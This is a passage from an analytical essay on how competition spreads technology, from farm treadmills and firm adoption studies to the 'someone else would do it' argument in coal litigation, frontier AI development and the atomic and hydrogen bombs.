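Firms compete for customers every day, so rivalry between them could spread a technique within a few years. A technique that spreads by conquest can take centuries to prevail, because wars between societies are rare. Firms also keep accounts, which economists can use to check how often rivalry spreads techniques this quickly.

### The agricultural treadmill

The American economist Willard Cochrane argued in 1958 that farmers were on a treadmill, adopting one new method after another just to stay where they were. Godden (1986), in *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change*, lists the conditions the argument depends on. New methods must keep arriving. Each farmer must be too small to affect the market price, so that cutting costs is the only way to protect income. Demand must respond little to price, since people don't eat much more when food gets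 cheaper, and supply must grow faster than demand. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) also attributes the long decline in farm prices to supply growing faster than demand.

Suppose 100 farmers each grow 20,000 bushels of wheat a year at a cost of $60,000. The price is $5 a bushel, so each earns $40,000. A new seed adds 2,000 bushels to a farm's yield and $2,000 to its costs. Each 1% increase in the wheat supply lowers the price by 2%. The table gives approximate prices and incomes as the seed spreads.

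| Farmers using the seed | Price per bushel | Income with the seed | Income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $5.00 | $48,000 | $40,000 |
| Half | $4.50 | $37,000 | $30,000 |
| All but one | $4.00 | $26,000 | $20,000 |

The first farmer to buy the new seed earns $8,000 more. By the time half the farmers have it, the price of the crop has fallen so far that those still using the old seed earn $10,000 a year less than before. Cochrane called this fall in price "a burr under the saddle" of the average farmer. Once all the farmers use the new seed, each earns about $26,000, much less than at the start, but any farmer who went back to the old seed would lose another $6,000.

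The gain has gone to the buyers, who used to pay $10 million for 2 million bushels and now get 2.2 million for $8.8 million. When the spectators in the theatre stood, they tired their legs and nobody benefited. The farmers' rivalry also hurts the farmers, but it makes bread cheaper for everyone else.

Godden disputes that falling crop prices encourage farmers to adopt new methods. In the example, the seed adds $8,000 to a farmer's income at the old crop price and only $6,000 at the new one. A farmer who always looked for the most profitable method would have bought the seed at the start, and the lower crop price makes it less profitable. Godden cites Zvi Griliches's finding that hybrid maize spread faster where it raised yields more. Godden also notes that British farmers could profitably adopt new methods between 1950 and 1970, despite falling prices for their produce, because machinery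 and materials were getting cheaper relative to labour and land.

The treadmill could still affect a farmer who was content with $40,000. If his income falls to $20,000, he may be unable to pay his debts, so he has to change how he farms or sell up. If he sells to a neighbour, farms get bigger. According to *Technique and Control*, Ellul also saw land passing into fewer hands and peasants leaving for the cities, but he thought technique itself was responsible. In Cochrane's theory, falling prices force farmers out.

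The farmers who stay in business are not necessarily the best ones. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, use the treadmill to examine why Black farmers fell from 14% of American farm operators in 1920 to 4% in 1969. They link the decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. A farmer who understands a new seed may still have to keep using the old one if he can't get a loan.

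### Survival and imitation

Cochrane's farmers know why they bought the seed, but the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets can select efficient methods even if nobody knows which methods are efficient. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. In the same way, profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their owners intended.

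Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully says that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use more machines and fewer workers will now have lower costs than the others. More of them will survive, so the average firm will become more mechanised even though no firm has changed its methods.

This is a weaker claim than "the best method wins". A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and Alchian notes that somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Markets can also select only from methods that someone has tried. A firm's long life does not prove that its methods are good, either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, each pair stopping when its players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after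 ten years, purely by luck.

Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms have in common, because under uncertainty they have little else to guide them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) made such copying central to their explanation of why organisations are so alike. They argue that the main pressure to rationalise now comes from the state and the professions rather than the market. Governments and powerful customers impose rules on organisations, while managers with the same professional training bring the same ideas to each job. Managers who don't know what works also imitate organisations that seem successful, which makes their own look legitimate.

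Meiji Japan's reforms, for example, can illustrate both theories. Its leaders wanted the strength to resist conquest, but they had to guess which Western institutions produced that strength.

The theories differ over what happens after firms copy a method. If Alchian is right, a firm that copies a useless and expensive method will have higher costs than its rivals, and will eventually drop the method or fail. But an elaborate planning system that does nothing for a firm's output could spread indefinitely if it makes banks more willing to lend, and the firms that use it might even earn more. So a method's widespread adoption is poor evidence that it makes firms better at producing anything. Better evidence comes from what firms do when competition suddenly increases, or when someone gives a better method to some of them at random.

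### Chinese imports and European firms

European firms faced such an increase when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007, comparing industries in which China's share of imports rose a lot with those in which it rose less.

An industry's own technical progress could affect how much it imports, so this comparison might confuse cause and effect. Bloom and his co-authors therefore also looked at textiles and clothing, where Europe removed its quotas on Chinese goods in 2002 and 2005. Imports of the affected products from China rose by 240% on average. The quotas had covered all women's dresses but only 5% of men's trousers, presumably because some industries had bargained harder than others half a century earlier. This means the firms that lost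 the most protection were not simply those whose technology was already changing fastest.

Across all the industries, a rise of ten percentage points in China's share of imports was associated with about 3.6% more computers per worker in surviving plants and about 2.6% higher productivity. Employment fell by 3.6%, and firms with less advanced technology shrank more and were more likely to close. The researchers estimated larger effects on computers and productivity when they used only the removal of the quotas. They calculated that Chinese competition accounted for about 14% of Europe's technical upgrading between 2000 and 2007. About half of this came from changes within firms, and half from business moving to firms that were already more advanced.

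They also found that the firms took out more patents, but this result is much less reliable. The researchers used the logarithm of patent counts, and because many firms had no patents and zero has no logarithm, they added one to every count. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, show how this can mislead. Between 2000 and 2005, average patents per textile firm fell from 0.72 to 0.042 where quotas had been binding, and from 1.97 to 0.11 elsewhere. Both falls are 94%, largely because many later applications were probably still pending when the data were collected. Adding one to each average changes the falls to 39% and 63%, which makes the firms facing Chinese competition seem to have done better.

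Campbell and Mau also found coding errors in a check meant to avoid this problem. After correcting the errors, they found no reliable link between Chinese competition and more patents. In *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (2021), Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen answer that the criticism concerns only one of their nine results. Their results on computers are more relevant here, because a firm can be quick to adopt existing methods without inventing any. These results make it likely that competition speeds up adoption, although the researchers themselves estimate that most of the upgrading had other causes.

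### Better methods that firms don't use

Productivity varies widely among firms making the same product, which suggests that competition doesn't quickly remove the inefficient ones. Chad Syverson, in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces on average almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Errors in measuring inputs or prices may explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

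Competition seems to narrow the productivity gap between firms. Ready-mixed concrete can't travel far before it sets, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. In a 2004 study, Syverson found fewer very unproductive plants in areas with dense demand, where builders could easily switch suppliers. A badly run plant can evidently survive more easily when its customers have no other supplier to turn to.

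Nearby rivals may put little pressure on a firm to adopt better technology. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a way to cut soccer ball panels that wasted less artificial leather, and gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan where many firms make the balls. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2014) reports that after fifteen months only five of the 35 were using it on any scale, though it would have benefited nearly all of them.

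The researchers suspected that the workers were the obstacle. Cutters and printers earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from saving leather, and the new method slowed them down at first. Some misled the owners about how well it worked. In a second experiment, Atkin and colleagues (2015) offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they could use the new method. This small payment significantly increased adoption. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that firm size and managers' ability didn't explain which firms adopted the method.

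An owner in Sialkot could ignore the new method because most of his rivals were ignoring it too. He only had to keep up with his actual competitors, as in Alchian's example of a race in which the runners loaf.

*Does Management Matter?* (2013) describes an experiment by Nicholas Bloom and four other economists on large textile firms near Mumbai, India, that lacked ordinary good management. Consultants spent several months helping randomly chosen plants with tasks such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines. Productivity in these plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. The exact productivity gain is uncertain, because the experiment involved only 28 plants in 17 firms and an earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) put it at 11%.

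The owners had failed to adopt these practices mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would be profitable. Competition hadn't driven the badly managed firms out of business, partly because owners of better firms didn't have time to run many more plants. When some of the economists returned nine years later, the original plants had dropped about half of the practices. Others had spread to more plants within the same firms, but few had demonstrably spread to other firms in the study.

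Firms with plenty of competitors can therefore go without a valuable method for years and stay in business. Indian textile firms may face weaker competition than most, but Syverson's figures suggest that firms in rich countries can also lag well behind their rivals and survive. A manager who says his firm must adopt a method to survive may be right in the long run but still have several years to decide.

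### Ordinary firms and AI

Most firms buy AI rather than build it, and their managers often hear that rivals will leave them behind if they don't adopt it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. In a survey of 4,454 chief executives that the accounting firm PwC published in January 2026, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both.

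These are executives' own estimates, and "using AI" may mean only light use. The executives in the first survey averaged about an hour and a half of use a week.

Low profits alone wouldn't show that AI is useless to these firms. The wheat farmers' incomes fell even though each farm produced 10% more wheat, because the benefit of the seed went to their customers. If AI had already put firms on a treadmill, we would expect their productivity to have risen while competition took away the profit. Most of the executives report no change in productivity, so the treadmill doesn't seem to explain why so many firms had adopted AI by the beginning of 2026.

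Fear of falling behind probably explains some of the investment in AI. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and 64% said this risk led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. IBM sells AI, so it has an interest in the subject, but the answer fits what DiMaggio and Powell would predict. The investment could also be a reasonable bet. The firms in Yotzov's survey expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the models have improved a great deal since these surveys.

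In some jobs, the gain from using AI is already well established. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. Firms that compete mainly on the cost of customer support may therefore be under real pressure to use AI, but an engineering firm that bought the same software could be copying them for no good reason.

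Waiting is also less dangerous for a firm than it was for Schmookler's tribes. A firm that waits a year can usually buy a better version of the technology from the same suppliers, after seeing what happened to the firms that went first. Waiting is riskier if early users gain something the firm can't buy later, such as customers who leave it and never come back.

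## The argument in premises, and whether someone else would do it

Managers who buy AI can often afford to wait. Some of the people who build it argue that waiting would achieve nothing, because somebody else would build the same thing. In full, their argument goes like this:

1. If we refrain, someone else will do the same thing at about the same time (the substitution premise).
2. The outcome is no better, or is worse, if they do it instead of us (the comparison premise).
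3. An act that leaves the outcome no worse is permissible (the permission premise).
4. Therefore we may do it.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. The substitution and comparison premises together imply that the world will be no worse if we go ahead. The permission premise is a moral claim that people who use the argument usually leave unstated, and many philosophers reject it.

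### Three versions

People use the argument to excuse themselves, to claim that they are doing good, or to justify self-defence, and each use depends on different premises.

| Version | What others will do | How the outcomes compare | The moral premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference, so we are excused | The same thing, on the same scale, at about the same time | No better if they do it | An act that leaves the outcome no worse is permissible |
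| We would do it better, so we should | Something similar, with a high enough probability | Worse if they do it | We should do some harm ourselves if that prevents greater harm |
| They would use it against us, so we must | Get the technology and threaten us with it | Worse for us if only they have it | We must protect ourselves, even if the world as a whole is no better off |

A company that expects to do less harm than a rival can argue for building a product even if the rival probably wouldn't build one. Suppose the company expects its own product to do 10 units of harm and a careless rival's product to do 50. If the company refrains, there is a 30% chance that the rival will build its product, so the expected harm is 15. The company can therefore argue that it should build. If the rival's product were no more harmful than the company's, a 30% chance would be a poor reason to build, because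 refraining would cut the expected harm from 10 to 3.

But this calculation assumes that the rival stays out of the market if the company goes in. If the rival has a 30% chance of building the product either way, going ahead raises the expected harm from 15 to 25. The substitution premise covers only what happens if the company refrains. Someone who claims to be the safer builder must also show that building keeps the careless rival out or makes the rival's product safer.

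Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their work, described this version in TIME in 2023. She wrote that people worry someone less responsible will sprint forward if "we" don't, where "we" can mean Western researchers in general or the staff of a single company. The difference matters because a forecast that China will build something if the West doesn't is no evidence about what happens if one Californian company drops out.

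A government that builds a weapon in self-defence has to claim that having the weapon will protect it, but it needn't claim that the world will be no worse as a result. Grace doubts that advanced AI would provide this protection, because the AI itself may win the race. A country that loses control of its own system gains no protection from having built it first.

### How the forecast can fail

There may be nobody else who can do it. For years, the Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Its managers couldn't argue that if they stopped selling the machines, a competitor would fill the orders the next month.

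Others may be able to do it only later or on a smaller scale. If a company with 100,000 chips gives up a training run, and only a company with 10,000 similar chips wants to take it on, the smaller company will either need about ten times as long to do the same computation or have to train a smaller model in the same time.

Our own work may also lead others to do the same. Google presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but it had not released a chatbot to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Anyone at OpenAI who had predicted in autumn 2022 that Google would soon have a public chatbot would have been right, but probably partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google might well have released one eventually anyway.

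The premise that someone else would do it requires only one willing substitute. If ten rivals each have a 10% chance of stepping in, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 65%. This makes the argument stronger when there are many rivals. But their decisions are rarely independent. Rivals who depend on the same chip supplier, or believe the same estimate of the danger, may all stay out.

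### The circle

As in the OpenMind example, rivals who act on the argument give each other evidence for it. Suppose two laboratories both build a dangerous system, though each would have preferred not to if the other had held back. Each was right to predict that the other would build. But the substitution premise is false here, because it requires that each would have built even if the other hadn't.

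The Hague Court of Appeal recognised this circle in 2018, in the Urgenda Foundation's suit against the Dutch state for cutting emissions too slowly. In a passage that the New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) later quoted, the Dutch judges said that if they accepted the state's defence, every state taken to court could argue that it need not act unless the others did. They called this a consequence that "cannot be accepted" and noted that Urgenda could not bring all those states before a Dutch court at once.

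Grace compares AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. One person knows that sprinting might break the ice, but he thinks Bob might sprint and that he would do it more carefully than Bob. Bob may be thinking the same about him. She adds that talk of an arms race encourages researchers and investors to pursue their own interests, so the argument can strengthen the race before anyone builds anything.

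The premise can be true despite the circle. Bob may be determined to run whatever anyone else does, in which case our waiting won't stop him. Signs that a rival's plans don't depend on ours include starting before us, having its own reasons for wanting the technology, and carrying on when others paused. If a rival announces that it must keep up with us, that suggests its plans do depend on ours.

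Restraint might spread in the same way. The New South Wales court, ruling on a proposed coal mine, thought that India or Indonesia might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines rather than open one to replace the Australian mine, though this was more a hope than a finding. India's coal output has since grown, passing a billion tonnes in the financial year 2024–25, but most of it was for power stations, whereas the Australian mine would have produced coal for steel.

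### When one supplier withdraws

For a commodity such as coal, economists can estimate how much of one supplier's lost output others will replace. When a supplier withdraws, the price rises, so buyers buy less and other suppliers produce more. Let d be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and s the percentage by which the other suppliers raise their output. These are the elasticities of demand and supply, both written as positive numbers.

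If the price has to rise by p% to close the gap, buyers' cuts close d × p of it and extra production closes s × p. The share closed by buyers is the net fall in consumption for each unit withdrawn:

d / (d + s)

If the two elasticities are equal, half of what the supplier withdraws stays off the market. If supply is three times as elastic as demand, a quarter stays off. Replacement is complete only if buyers don't respond to price at all, or if other suppliers can produce any additional amount at the same unit cost. The formula assumes a competitive market and a small withdrawal.

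In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management, the American agency that leases federal land to mining companies, was considering four leases that would extend the life of two Wyoming mines, which together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The bureau assumed that if it refused the leases, other mines would supply the same amount of coal, so it decided that refusing would not reduce national emissions. A district court upheld the decision.

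On appeal, in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Briscoe (2017) wrote for the judges that the bureau had no evidence for this assumption, and that it was also "irrational" because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The bureau had relied on a forecast by the government's energy statisticians, but the same forecast included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more in 2030 and Americans used 16% less of it.

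Those two figures imply a demand elasticity of roughly 0.3. If the supply elasticity of other mines were 1, which is only a guess, coal use would fall by 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, of the output lost. The two mines produced 230 million tons a year, so closing them would cut coal use by about 53 million tons a year. Emissions would fall by a smaller proportion, since power stations would burn gas in place of some of that coal. This is a rough illustration, partly because the calculation works best for small withdrawals and the two mines produced a fifth of the national supply.

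The bureau had also said that the replacement coal would probably cost more and do more environmental harm. This prediction would help the bureau argue that its own mines were better, but it weakens the claim that refusing the leases would make no difference, because people buy less coal when it costs more.

Wyoming had a better argument. It told the court that the replacement coal would come from the same coalfield at the same low cost. If so, the price would hardly rise and almost as much coal would be sold. Briscoe answered that the bureau had never said this when it made its decision, and had instead pointed to mines outside the region.

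According to E&E News' *Court spurns BLM’s ‘irrational’ approach to climate review*, this was the first major decision by a federal appeals court to deal directly with perfect substitution. Its practical effect was limited because the judges ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and the relevant law allows an agency to choose the more harmful option if it discloses its reasons and they are rational.

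### Courts that disagreed

In the New South Wales case, Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut mine, Rocky Hill, in a scenic valley north of Newcastle. The mine would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. The company's economist argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and emissions would be at least as high. The economist added that they might be higher, because Australian mines operate to stricter standards. The company was claiming both that its mine made no difference and that it was the better alternative.

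The court rejected both claims. It found no evidence about prices or rival sources of coal to support the conclusion that foreign mines would replace this one. It also noted that coal experts on both sides agreed that other Australian mines already operating or approved could meet current and likely demand.

This last finding weakens the company's claim about dirtier foreign mines, but it supports the claim that someone else would supply the coal. If those Australian mines dug more, the customers would burn just as much. To judge whether they would burn less, the court would have needed an estimate of how far the price would rise, and it had none. It put the burden of proof on the company, so its ruling doesn't establish that refusing the mine would reduce emissions by any particular amount.

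The judge, Brian Preston, also said that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might cause the same impact. This is an objection to the permission premise, and it would apply even if replacement were certain. But climate change was only an additional reason for refusing the mine. Preston thought it should be refused for its planning, visual and social impacts alone.

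*Gloucester Resources case*, an account of the litigation, calls the company's argument the "Drug Dealers Defence". It lists eight earlier cases, from 2005 to 2018, in which the federal government, the Federal Court or Queensland courts accepted some variation of the argument. In one of these, Queensland's Court of Appeal in 2016 let stand a finding that power stations would burn the same amount of coal with or without the Alpha mine. After the Rocky Hill ruling, the New South Wales planning commission rejected the argument when it refused the much larger Bylong mine in 2019.

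Dutch courts have ruled both ways in the case against the oil company Shell. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, known as scope 3 emissions, though Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those. Shell argued that competitors would take its place. The court replied that this remained to be seen, since other companies would also have to do their part to meet the Paris climate targets.

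Shell appealed, and in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024) the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that it had a duty to limit its emissions but found no sound basis for imposing a percentage. The court then considered replacement separately. Under Dutch law a claimant must have a sufficient interest in the order it asks for, so the court compared the world with and without the order, which is very nearly the test that the substitution premise needs.

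About two-thirds of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could therefore have obeyed the order by reselling less, while the same producers supplied the same customers through another trader. Shell's economic expert pointed to Enron, a large energy trader whose bankruptcy in 2001 affected the oil market for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over its business. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that had brought the case, replied that Shell also refines, stores and ships fuel, and that rivals couldn't easily replace all this.

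The judges agreed with Shell on this point. According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), they thought an order on scope 3 emissions would be ineffective because other companies could take over Shell's buying and reselling. But they did not accept Shell's other argument, that it had no control over what its customers burned, and answered that Shell had set targets for those emissions itself.

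The American and Dutch rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a producer is harder to replace than a trader. Opening a mine or an oil field takes years and usually costs more than running an existing one, so other producers replace lost output slowly and incompletely. A trader mainly needs contracts, credit and storage, which other traders already have. According to Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024), the Dutch appeal ruling seems to leave room for a new case about Shell's planned investments. NL Times' *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026) reports that Milieudefensie brought one in April 2026. In that case, Shell ought to find it harder to prove that other producers would fully replace its output.

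The original case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell still calls a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. The court will review how the appeal judges applied the law and explained their findings, but will take no new evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) expects a decision in early 2027, and Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) in the second or third quarter of 2027.

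### When only the date changes

The coal formula doesn't suit a technology that its owner can copy cheaply. To replace a closed mine's output, other mines have to dig more coal, but a company with finished software can supply millions more customers if it has enough computers. Once a second developer has the technology, that developer can largely replace the first. Until then there may be no replacement, so a developer who refrains mainly changes when the technology arrives.

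Suppose developer A would finish a system in January, B in April and C in December. If A alone stops, the system arrives three months later. If B alone stops, it still arrives in January, so B can truthfully say that its restraint would not delay anything. But if A and B both stop, the delay is eleven months, eight of them because of B's decision, so whether B makes a difference depends on what A does.

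The value of a delay depends on the technology and on what people do in the meantime. Three months might be enough to fix a known fault, but hardly enough to negotiate a treaty. If the system would save lives, a three-month delay means that people die who could have been saved. "At about the same time" therefore has no fixed meaning in the substitution premise, since a delay is small enough to ignore only if nothing important would happen during it.

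### Replacement time in frontier AI

In frontier AI, the time between one developer's release and a rival's comparable release gives a first estimate of how long replacement would take. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which broadly matched or beat it, almost a year later. Rivals followed the next big step faster. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. Google released an experimental model of the same kind on 19 December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, on 20 January 2025. By the end of 2025 the leaders were very close together, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 within 23 days.

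Developers outside the United States were further behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated at the beginning of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months.

If one leading American developer stopped, the others would probably take no more than about three months, and often only weeks, to build what it would have built. If it wasn't the most advanced of them, its withdrawal might not delay the frontier at all. If all the leading American developers stopped, the delay would be about seven months, and possibly over a year.

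These estimates could be too low, because the gaps measure how fast developers catch up when somebody is ahead of them. A follower already knows that an advance is possible, and it can often study the leader's published papers, hire the leader's staff or train its own model on the leader's outputs. A Chinese developer with nobody to follow might need far longer than seven months to make each advance.

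They could also be too high, because a company that closed would free up engineers, chips, customers and investors' money, and its rivals would take much of this. Release dates are an imperfect guide, because a developer may have had a model for months before releasing it to the public. And a company that gave up a profitable business because it feared a catastrophe might persuade some governments, or its rivals' employees, to take the danger more seriously, an effect that gaps between past releases can't measure.

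The substitution premise is close to true for a single developer if it concerns only when a given capability arrives. But developers can't combine their individual excuses into an excuse for the whole group. Each of the three leading American companies might truthfully say that the other two would replace it within weeks, but if all three stopped, the capability would probably arrive at least several months later.

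## Four historical tests: two bombs, germ weapons and supersonic airliners

American leaders have faced this argument several times, and in some cases historians have since found out what the rival was doing. The feared rival was Germany for the atomic bomb in 1939, and the Soviet Union for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and germ weapons in 1969. By 1971, Britain, France and the Soviet Union were all flying supersonic airliners. The United States built both bombs but gave up its germ weapons and its supersonic airliner.

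### The atomic bomb

Within months of Otto Hahn's discovery of uranium fission, physicists who had fled from Hitler worried that Germany would use it to build a weapon. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, in a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard helped write.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, thought it wrong for a scientist to work on an atomic bomb. *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008), a profile of him, describes how he wrestled with his conscience, knowing that other scientists might not share his scruples. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes his later explanation that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. He never meant them to drop it, even on the Germans.

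Rotblat's reason was self-defence, and even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was arguably enough to justify starting work on it.

The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb could not be built in time to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues went on trying to build a reactor, but never got one to sustain a chain reaction. The Americans began their full-scale effort, the Manhattan Project, also in 1942, so they spent most of the money after the German army had given up on a bomb.

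They didn't know this. In late 1943 they set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German atomic research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that one of Heisenberg's colleagues had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to making one.

Rotblat, who had moved to the American laboratory at Los Alamos, already had doubts about the project, because the Americans were finding the work so slow and expensive that Germany seemed unlikely to build a bomb first. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biography, quotes him as saying he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's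 allies.

When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. They conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

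According to Rotblat, the colleagues who stayed most often said they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. This is one man's account, forty years later, of people he disagreed with, and few of them may have known what Alsos had found. But the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

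The American project also helped create the next rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. After Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years. It took four years and six weeks, yet nearly everyone in the government was astonished. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, recounts this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975).

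Edward Teller and other physicists now wanted a crash programme to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They argued that the Soviet Union was bound to build one eventually, and that if the United States held back, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the Super. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the bomb a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed the effort. They objected that the Super's power had no limit and that its main use would be to kill civilians. They didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more work on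 atomic bombs for the battlefield.

The members disagreed about what to promise. Oppenheimer and five others wanted the United States to commit itself unconditionally to not developing a hydrogen bomb. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. They also argued that an American programme wouldn't deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought the Americans could probably detect a test by any country that broke it. They too thought the United States could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs.

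The committee accepted that the Soviet Union might go ahead, and mainly disputed that this would leave the United States much worse off. Truman seems to have decided solely on the basis that the Soviet Union might go ahead. According to the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson, Truman asked his advisers on 31 January 1950 whether the Russians could do it. When they said yes, he answered that the United States had no choice.

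The Soviet Union had started its own high-priority programme at about the same time. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, the first true hydrogen device, with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. In August 1953 Soviet scientists tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, but it was probably weaker than the largest American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike.

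York asks what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his example. He assumes that the Americans would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and responded with a crash programme. The actual programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At that speed, one begun in August 1953 would have succeeded in about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. York expects it would have gone somewhat faster, partly because computers had improved, and puts the American test between September 1955 and April 1956.

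He considered this the worst plausible case. He thought the Soviet bomb would more likely have come only in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists wouldn't have known without Mike that a much better design existed. Even if they had been first by several months, it usually takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal. Meanwhile, the United States would have had an atomic bomb more than thirty times as powerful as the one it dropped on Hiroshima.

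Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and would have pressed on. His account undermines the committee's hope of setting an example, but it does little to weaken York's argument, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would press on.

York's timetable is easier to dispute. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial design in 1951, while preparing a test that the United States had planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Scientists who started later might have needed much longer to find it. York also suggested that fallout from the Mike test may have given Soviet scientists clues. They later said they had learned nothing useful from it, so his estimate of a long Soviet delay is also less certain.

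A Soviet lead might also have frightened people even if it had little military effect. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans thought they had fallen behind, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer changed his mind after the 1951 breakthrough, and Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that a Soviet bomb was inevitable.

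York is probably right that the United States would have stayed safe. It had more than a thousand atomic bombs by 1953, so it wouldn't have been defenceless even if his dates were off by a year. The benefit of waiting is much less clear. York hoped that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who cared more about arms control than Truman and Stalin had, might have agreed to do without the hydrogen bomb, but he thought the chance of this was much less than even.

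### Germ weapons

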